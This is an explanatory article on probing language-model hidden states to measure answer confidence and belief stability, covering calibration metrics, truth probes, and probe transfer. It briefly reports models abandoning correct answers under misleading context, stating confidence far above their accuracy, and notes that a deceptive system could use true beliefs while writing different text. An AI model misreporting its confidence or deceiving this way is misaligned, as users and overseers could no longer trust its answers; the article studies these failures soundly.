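# Reading a Language Model's Confidence and the Stability of Its Beliefs from Its Activations

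## What does it mean to read confidence or belief from inside a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, that don't appear in its reply. Researchers can recover information from activations with small classifiers called probes. Some probes detect whether a noun is singular or plural. Others are meant to detect something closer to a mental state, such as how likely the model's answer is to be right or whether the model treats a statement as true.

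Asking a model how sure it is would be simpler than reading its activations, but the model generates its reply by the same process that produced any mistake the reply should flag. Activations offer a second source of evidence. What they show depends on which activations a researcher reads and what the probe learned to predict, and researchers use the terms "confidence" and "belief" for several quite different measurements.

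### Hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The capital of Australia is", for example, it can add information from "capital" and "Australia" to the vector for "is". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Canberra" a high probability in this example.

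A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the residual stream as the communication channel between layers. It carries what early layers have computed about the text to later layers, so it is a natural place to look for confidence or belief.

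Even a short input produces many activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a twenty-token sentence produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers. Researchers often read only the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole input. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) instead combine the vectors of many tokens because, they argue, a single position keeps only a compressed and filtered version of what came before.

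### The linear probe

A probe takes a hidden state as input and predicts a label, while the model itself stays unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear version to Alain and Bengio, in 2016. It fits on one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives the total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies. If the direction separates correct statements from incorrect ones, researchers call it a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*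 (2026) studies these directions.

To train a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, runs each through the model once and stores the hidden states. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, commonly −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. This penalty is large for confident errors. When the label is 1, it is 4.6 if p is 0.01, compared with 0.7 if p is an undecided 0.5. Fitting the probe takes little computation. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which uses probes to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, reports fitting one to 10,000 stored states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

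A good fit to the training examples means very little, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can separate almost any 4,097 points into two groups, even if the labels are random. Only its score on examples left out of training is informative. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India". About 55% of the statements are for training, 20% for choosing the layer and adjusting the probe's probabilities, and 25% for the final test. Each city appears in only one portion, so training on a city can't raise the probe's test score. Choosing the layer on separate data also matters, because the best of forty layers will look better than it is if the same examples are used to choose and test it.

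A probe that succeeds on unseen data may be extracting an answer the model had already computed, or it may be computing the answer itself from other information in the hidden state. To address this, researchers use control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels.

### Four quantities that share a name

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney". At least four numbers could pass for its confidence.

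One measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens. The model assigns each token a probability given everything before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Both measures depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The answers were equally correct in both cases, so a token probability means little unless the researcher also reports the text that preceded the answer.

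Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that it reflects both whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. A poor result could come from a failure at either step.

Measuring the other two quantities requires probes. Researchers train a confidence probe on the model's own answers, marked right or wrong, to predict whether the model's next answer will be right. They train a truth probe on statements marked true or false, regardless of who wrote them. In this case, the truth probe's input would be "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

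Truth probes and confidence probes both learn from labels about correctness, but only the confidence probe's labels depend on which model gave the answers. Using a stronger model would change many of those labels, while the labels of the truth probe's statements would stay the same. A confidence probe can also do well by detecting that a question is hard, without using any information about the particular answer. A truth probe that used only the topic's difficulty would fail, because "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are about equally difficult but have different labels.

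So the four measures can disagree without contradiction. "Sydney" may be by far the most likely continuation, and the model may state 95% confidence, while the confidence probe gives 0.4 and the truth probe 0.1. A similar separation appears in real models. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction of an accuracy probe and the direction behind stated confidence are nearly at right angles, so moving a hidden state along one would barely change the reading on the other.

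### Strength and stability

All four numbers measure strength, meaning how firmly the model holds something at a single moment. A strong reading may or may not persist when the conversation changes.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can answer a question consistently and still change its answer when the context changes. Asked to name the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, a model consistently answered Marcelo Viana, so its belief was as strong as repeated sampling can measure. But when the researchers showed it a group of peers who agreed on Jacob Palis, it changed its answer. They also added misleading context to 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The study measured strength by agreement among sampled answers, not with a probe, but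 any measure that looks at one prompt at a time can miss this kind of instability.

The model was not necessarily wrong to switch. Agreement among several peers is some evidence, and a person might waver too. Stability describes how a belief responds to a change, not how good the belief is. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false judgement that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable but useless.

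Dies and colleagues base their own measure on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account, in which a stable belief stays probable when the believer supposes anything else that they do not reject. For example, a model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" without ruling out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief in the first claim would then be unstable, because supposing the second makes the first improbable. Dies and colleagues use a probe to sort statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. For a believed statement P, they take every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, give the model the sentence "Given x, P", and use a second probe to estimate the probability of P given x. The stability of P is the share of these statements for which the estimate stays above the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements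 and the estimate stays above the threshold for 150 of them, the stability of P is 0.75.

The strength of a belief and its stability are related, but neither can be reliably inferred from the other. Across 12 models and three subject areas, strength typically accounted for between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of equal strength and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This is suggestive, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Stability scores also depend on the choice of probe and on how the conditional probability is estimated, so a score of 0.75 can only be interpreted by comparison with other scores from the same procedure.

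### Scoring a confidence signal

A confidence signal can be too high or too low, and it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Detecting these two failures requires different measures.

Calibration concerns the numbers. A calibrated source is right 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

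ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

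Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 0.9 confidence and five with 0.6, and three in each group are right. The first group is overconfident by 0.3 and the second is exactly calibrated, so ECE is half of 0.3, or 0.15. For the Brier score, the 0.9 group has three squared errors of 0.01 and two of 0.81, and the 0.6 group has three of 0.16 and two of 0.36. The total is 2.85, so the average is 0.285. For AUROC, there are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in six, and twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. Higher confidence therefore gives no information about which of these answers are right, even though an ECE of 0.15 might look tolerable.

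Two variations, each with six right answers out of ten, show how badly ECE can mislead on its own.

| Ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 (three right), five at 0.6 (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.9 (all right), five at 0.6 (one right) | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.92 |

The middle row is the degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about. Using the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer gets a perfect ECE. The bottom row has the worst ECE of the three, even though it is by far the most useful signal.

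The Brier score orders the rows more sensibly because it responds to both failures. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the original example, 0.24 of the 0.285 is uncertainty, which is the same for any source with 60% accuracy, and the other 0.045 is calibration error from the overconfident group. Resolution, which lowers the score when answers are sorted into groups with different accuracy, is zero.

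Calibration error is also easier to repair than poor sorting. A user with enough past answers could learn to read the bottom row's 0.9 as 1.0 and its 0.6 as 0.2, which would eliminate its calibration error. But no rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can improve AUROC. Sarfati and colleagues compared a confidence probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts. The probe had less than half the calibration error, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. But the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated on that test but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so the result gives little reason to think that the hidden states contained more information about which forecasts would fail than the model's stated confidence did.

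On questions that invite popular misconceptions, probes can separate right answers from wrong ones better than methods based on a model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, while output-based methods scored 0.44 to 0.64. It suggests that the model asserts the misconception confidently, so its output reflects what it believes and gives no hint of the error. The paper limits the advantage to this kind of data. A probe that flags a confidently held error is hardly measuring the model's doubt, so it is unclear in what sense it reads "confidence".

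The better a confidence signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the fewer correct answers a model loses when it withholds doubtful ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. That share falls below 5% only once AUROC reaches about 0.95.

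### When a representation counts as a belief

These scores also apply to a truth probe, but a high score does not settle whether the model believes what the probe reads. That depends partly on what "belief" means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes belief, which one has or lacks, from credence, which comes in degrees. It also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. A probe on hidden states can read only the active kind. While a model processes a cake recipe, its hidden states may contain nothing about Canberra, even if it would correctly name the city as Australia's capital a moment later. For people who want to avoid a dispute about machine minds, Chalmers suggests terms that assume less, such as "models"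 and "probabilities". "Belief" can also be used in this limited way, to mean a stance on a statement that a system represents and uses, with no claim about consciousness.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), gives the fullest account of what such a stance would require. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a language model would care about winning one. However, we can fully inspect a model's internal workings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal representation of truth, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

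Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If beliefs are worth attributing to a model at all, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled, unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. A probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included the word "not".

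A coherence test would have caught that failure. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the reading. The representation should also extend to combinations of statements. Without this consistency, it would be hard to say what the model believed. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, the model should not represent the number of stars in the Milky Way as both odd and even, and checking this doesn't require knowing the number. But coherence is far too easy to satisfy. The set of things most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent, and so is the set of things true in a consistent work of fiction.

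Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity, the demand that one method of decoding work across subjects, on largely pragmatic grounds. Researchers want to read beliefs on topics where they do not already know the answer, and they can do that only if a probe trained on statements about cities also works on medicine. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity in current models. Uniformity would also not be enough by itself, because a direction that tracked how often textbooks repeat a claim might be the same in every subject.

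The last standard is use, which means that the model must draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it produces text. This standard ties the representation to action, as folk psychology and decision theory both do with belief. A researcher can test it by changing the hidden state along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the output changes to match, or by comparing stated beliefs with decisions, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does. Use alone is not enough to show belief, because a model also uses the number of a noun to choose between "is" and "are", and nobody would call that a belief. Use is also the hardest of the four standards to test thoroughly, since a truthful system and a deceptive one would both rely on true beliefs but produce very different text.

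The four standards describe a model at a single point in time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a stability requirement. They note that a model's beliefs might change during training or a conversation, and they leave open whether to add the requirement.

On many accounts of belief, a system can have beliefs without internal representations. Decision theorists reconstruct beliefs from preferences, and people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for millennia without observing each other's brains. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief by how much internal structure they require, from those that require only the right dispositions to those that require representations. Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough.

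In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply that idea using only models' answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and gave models 16 different prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's premises, that a model's behaviour provides too little evidence for reading its beliefs. It also means that an interpretationist could still attribute beliefs to one of these models even if no probe ever found a uniform truth direction in it, because the evidence for those beliefs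 doesn't depend on such a direction.

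## How well can hidden states predict whether an answer is right?

Smolin and Wilder inferred degrees of belief from answers alone. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an influential early study of whether models can recognise their own correct answers, also began with the output. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, then asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True).

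Kadavath and colleagues' other measure, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question ("I know"), whatever particular answer it gives. They sampled many answers to each question, graded them, and trained an extra output head on the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. P(IK) worked well on questions like those in its training set, but it generalized only partly to new tasks and was poorly calibrated on them. Confidence probes have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

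### Building a confidence probe

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer.

Xi and colleagues gave each model about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and had a larger model grade each answer against a reference answer. An audit of 200 graded answers found one clear grading error. Qwen3-14B got about 73% of its training questions right.

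The next choice is which token to read. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the end of the chain of thought, the answer itself and the confidence score after it. They chose the last token before the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning, because only that position worked reliably across models, datasets and sampling settings.

They fitted a separate logistic probe at each layer, with a penalty on large weights to make it less likely to memorise the training examples. They used other TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and the size of the penalty. The best layers were about 60% of the way through each model (layer 24 of 40 for Qwen and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral). The choice is not very secure, because forty versions of the Qwen probe were almost tied on the TriviaQA validation questions. On another dataset, the worst of the forty had an ECE of 0.079, against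 0.014 for the chosen one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave no consistent improvement.

The fitted probe may still need calibrating. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 75% of the time, a researcher can map 0.9 to 0.75. Platt scaling does this with a fitted sigmoid curve, and isotonic regression does it with a step function that never decreases. The researcher should fit the correction on answers that the probe did not train on, because a probe's scores on its own training examples tend to be too extreme. Some probes hardly need correcting. The one for Qwen had an ECE of 0.015 on new TriviaQA questions without correction.

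### One answer or a success rate

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A probe can therefore predict either whether one particular answer is right or how often the model would be right over many attempts. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call agreement with the correctness of a particular answer "response calibration" and agreement with the success rate "capability calibration".

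Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. The ideal estimate of its success rate is 0.7, which has a Brier score of 0 when the target is the success rate. When the target is a single answer, the same estimate has a squared error of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. For any estimate made from the question alone,

expected Brier score on single answers = Brier score on success rates + average of μ(1 − μ)

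where μ is the success rate on each question. The last term comes from the model's own randomness, and a better probe cannot reduce it. Brier scores from studies with different targets are therefore not comparable.

A person who has received one answer wants to know whether it is right, but a system deciding how many attempts to make needs the model's success rate on the problem, μ, because the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. With a success rate of 0.2, four attempts give a 59% chance. Yang and colleagues used this formula to predict the results of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The mean squared error was 0.013 using a probe's estimates of μ, and 0.154 using perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right. The probe did much worse on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, with an error of 0.299.

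Researchers label a question with a success rate by sampling k answers and taking the fraction that are right. The standard error of that fraction is √(μ(1 − μ)/k), where μ is the true success rate, so it is at most 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100. But probes trained on the 10-sample labels did about as well. On TriviaQA, the Brier scores (lower is better) with 10 and 100 samples were 0.112 and 0.110 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.108 and 0.116 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.086 and 0.103 for gpt-oss-20b. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores differed by less than 0.001. Each probe trained on 7,473 questions, so errors in individual labels probably averaged out.

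### Probes compared with a model's output

Xi and colleagues tested their TriviaQA probe, unchanged, on three other sets of factual questions. EntityQuestions asks for simple facts about named people, places and things, NQ-open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and SimpleQA contains short questions that are hard for language models. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
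|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.704 |

The model's stated confidence was far too high, especially on the harder sets. The probe was much better calibrated and also ranked answers better, so on these factual questions the hidden states contained information about errors that the stated confidence did not reflect. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe had no such advantage in ranking.

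The probe learned from thousands of marked answers and the stated confidence did not, but this alone does not explain the probe's advantage. Xi and colleagues also used marked answers to improve predictions from the output. They fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence on TriviaQA, which reduced its ECE there to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. But on the other three datasets its ECE still averaged 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. They also trained a classifier on features of the output: the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.858 on TriviaQA but averaged only 0.697 on the other datasets, where the probe averaged 0.814.

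Token probability did worse than stated confidence in this study, with an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that the answer has often already appeared in the model's reasoning, so its tokens get a high probability when the model repeats it, whether or not it is right.

On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gives its chosen option can predict correctness nearly as well as a linear probe on its hidden states. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested four models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the option's probability had an AUROC of 0.809 and the probe had 0.811. The probe helped much more for Qwen3-8B, where the option's probability was less informative. There, the AUROC was 0.650 for the probability and 0.829 for the probe.

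Dakhmouche and colleagues also had the models answer TriviaQA questions and then judge their own answers, as in P(True). A probe on the activations from this process had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True) and 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Other information in the activations could also predict correctness, so the probe's higher scores do not show that it was reading the model's self-judgement.

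Agreement between sampled answers is a stronger alternative to probes, but it takes much more computation. Yang and colleagues compared a probe that read only the question with the share of 20 sampled answers that matched the most common one. Across three models and seven datasets, agreement had the better (lower) Brier score in 12 of the 21 combinations. It required generating 20 full answers per question, whereas the probe took less computation than generating a single token. Agreement did badly on SimpleQA, where models often repeated the same wrong answer. For Olmo-3-7B, its Brier score there was 0.114, compared with 0.013 for the probe.

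Yang and colleagues also compared these probes with stated confidence and with a version of P(True) that asks whether the model can answer a question, without showing it an answer. Even after both output measures were recalibrated with isotonic regression, the probe had the best Brier score on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. The probe was never the best for gpt-oss-20b, where stated confidence was unusually informative and usually had the best score.

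The results for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 show that the best signal can depend on the measure. Rank correlation is 1 if a signal ranks the problems in the same order as their success rates, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Signal | Rank correlation | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.0186 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.36 | 0.026 | 0.0216 |
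| Probe | 0.54 | 0.046 | 0.0216 |

The probe was clearly better at ranking the problems, but it was less well calibrated than stated confidence, both before and after stated confidence was corrected with isotonic regression. The correction made the calibration of stated confidence worse, because what was learned from the training problems did not fit the test problems. The model solves about 96% of MATH-500, so it can be almost perfectly calibrated there by being confident about everything. Yang and colleagues did not apply isotonic regression to the probe, which might have closed some of the gap in ECE. The probe would still be better for choosing which problems to send to a stronger model.

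### Hard questions and wrong answers

Even a probe with an AUROC as high as 0.948 may mostly be separating easy questions from hard ones. AUROC measures how often the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and in a large test those two answers almost always belong to different questions.

Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared right and wrong answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, this comparison lowered the Qwen probe's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.743. Across all four datasets, the AUROC was 0.650, about the same as the 0.637 they got by counting how often each answer appeared. Most of the probe's success came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

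As a result, the probe was not much use for choosing among answers. With 32 answers to each TriviaQA question, taking the one with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for taking the most common answer. A perfect selector would have reached 87.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers was right. On NQ-open, the probe was less accurate than taking the most common answer, at 45.8% against 49.2%.

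Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a probe to choose between a model's answer and a human one. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B, calibrated it and took whichever answer had the higher confidence. The probe gave usable scores for seven datasets, but the combination beat both the model and the humans on only two, by 2.2 percentage points on a test of emotional intelligence and by 0.8 on a test of lie detection. On the emotional intelligence test, choosing with the probe gave 48.3% accuracy, while always choosing a right answer when either source had one would have given 62.1%. The method also depends on how well the humans judge their own confidence, so errors in their judgments could also have limited its accuracy.

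### Moving a probe to new questions

A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated there. When Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to Qwen3-14B's answers on MATH-500, it had an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.398, against 0.045 for stated confidence. The model was right 94% of the time on this test, so overconfidence added little to the ECE of its stated confidence.

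Xi and colleagues attribute the probe's poor calibration to this difference in accuracy, since the model was right on only 73% of TriviaQA, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Accuracy on EntityQuestions was 27%, much further from the training level, yet the probe's ECE there was 0.014. The switch from recalling facts to solving mathematics problems probably mattered too. Because the probe already ranks answers well, a modest number of mathematics answers graded as right or wrong could be enough to recalibrate it.

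Probes that predict whether a judge model's verdict is right show a similar weakness on easy material. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such probes on models that compare two responses and pick the better one. On JudgeBench, a difficult set that the probes had not trained on, their ECE averaged 0.085 across six judges, against 0.162 for stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.040 against 0.129 for the probes. The probes' estimates were too low there, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to match their high accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is useful where false assurance would do harm. That is reasonable for medical or legal advice, but the probabilities are still inaccurate.

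Transfer can also fail completely. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, where the model is right 96% of the time, and tested it on SimpleQA, where the model is right 4% of the time. The probe's Brier score was 0.863, while answering 0.5 to every question would have scored no worse than 0.25. The probe had seen very few failures in training and gave high confidence to questions the model could not answer. Training on both GSM8K and TriviaQA lowered the Brier score on SimpleQA to 0.071 and slightly improved the result on GSM8K. But it made the result on MATH-500 worse, so more varied training data does not guarantee better transfer.

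### Errors that a model repeats

To separate guesses from settled answers, Xi and colleagues trained a new probe on MMLU questions and asked Qwen3-14B each test question with its options in four orders. They grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer changed with the order.

| Model's usual answer | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 99% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
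| Changes with the order | 42% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| The same wrong answer in every order | 4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe detected when the model was guessing, while the model's stated confidence barely reflected it. But the probe gave higher scores to answers that were consistently wrong than to answers that changed, even though the changing answers were right ten times as often. In this test, the score tracked how consistent an answer was more closely than whether it was right. The probe was still well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.030, because most of the answers the model gives consistently are right.

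Other failures are easier to detect. Qwen3-14B got 93% of SimpleQA wrong. The TriviaQA probe had an ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA, so its average score there can't have been above about 0.14. A probe on a reasoning trace can therefore give low scores when a model lacks the answer, but high scores when it has firmly learned the wrong one.

This appears to conflict with *The Confidence Manifold*, in which probes did well on questions that invite popular misconceptions. The training examples may explain the difference. A probe trained on many misconceptions can learn what they have in common, but only a small share of ordinary exam questions produce consistent errors. If so, researchers can't rely on a general confidence probe to detect misconceptions missing from its training set.

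### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

A probe needs access to hidden states, which companies usually do not provide when they offer models through a text interface. Xi and colleagues avoid this problem by training the model itself to output the probe's score. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation because the model learns from its own answers.

Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and scored every response with the probe. They then replaced the model's stated confidence, both in its reasoning and beside its final answer, with the probe's score. For example, Qwen3-14B had answered, with a confidence of 85, that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe scored the response 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. Another model discarded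 responses whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely" beside a score of 35. They then finetuned the base version of the model, from before it was trained as an assistant, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

On the three datasets outside TriviaQA, the average ECE of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Finetuning on the same kind of responses without replacing the confidence numbers left ECE at 0.522, so the gain came from the probe's scores. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points with or without the replacement. Labelling each response with the average probe score for its question gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.099. This fits the earlier finding that the probe judges questions better than it judges individual answers.

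An alternative is to label each question with the model's actual success rate over the sampled answers. With ten samples, this label was more accurate than the average probe score, with a typical error of 0.077 against 0.187. But the student trained on it did worse than the one trained on average probe scores, with an ECE of 0.227 on the three other datasets.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues made hybrid labels. When they kept the probe's ordering of the responses but used the values of the success rates, ECE was 0.145. When they kept the ordering by success rate but used the probe's values, it was 0.233. The ordering therefore accounted for most of the benefit. They argue that the probe's ordering depends only on information in the hidden states, which the student can learn to use on new questions, whereas success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden states do not reflect, and the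 student can only memorise that part. The students did reproduce the probe's ordering more closely, which supports this explanation. But the probe read the finished reasoning model and the student started from the base version, so the explanation assumes that both represent the relevant information similarly.

The student also did well on MATH-500, where the original probe had been badly calibrated. Although the student had trained only on trivia, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872. It had learned the probe's ability to rank answers without its poor calibration.

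ConfTuner, which trains a model's final confidence score directly on whether its answers are right, had a slightly higher ECE than self-distillation on the three other datasets, at 0.125, but a better AUROC, at 0.815. Its confidence scores were less consistent. Among responses that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, 28% had a final score more than 20 points away from the earlier one, compared with 0.1% after self-distillation.

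Finetuning a student model on the probe's scores also passes on the probe's weakness at detecting wrong answers that a model gives in every order. In the MMLU test, the student stated an average confidence of 0.69 in such answers.

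## Where does a model compute its confidence, and does it use it?

A probe that predicts whether an answer is right shows that the model's hidden states contain relevant information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model usually states low confidence on questions about minor sports. A probe could predict its stated confidence from any hidden state that encodes the topic, even one that doesn't affect the confidence the model states. To find out which states affect the output, researchers change them and check whether the output changes.

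### Neurons that adjust next-token confidence

An early study of this kind, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), looked at how sure a model is of its next token. It examined neurons in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. Some of them, called entropy neurons, have large weights but almost no direct effect on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, because they write to directions that the final conversion into scores maps to almost zero.

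Entropy neurons act through layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size just before the model converts it into token scores. An active entropy neuron makes the state larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it and the scores move closer together. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the scores changes these to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the top token stays the same but the model is less sure of it.

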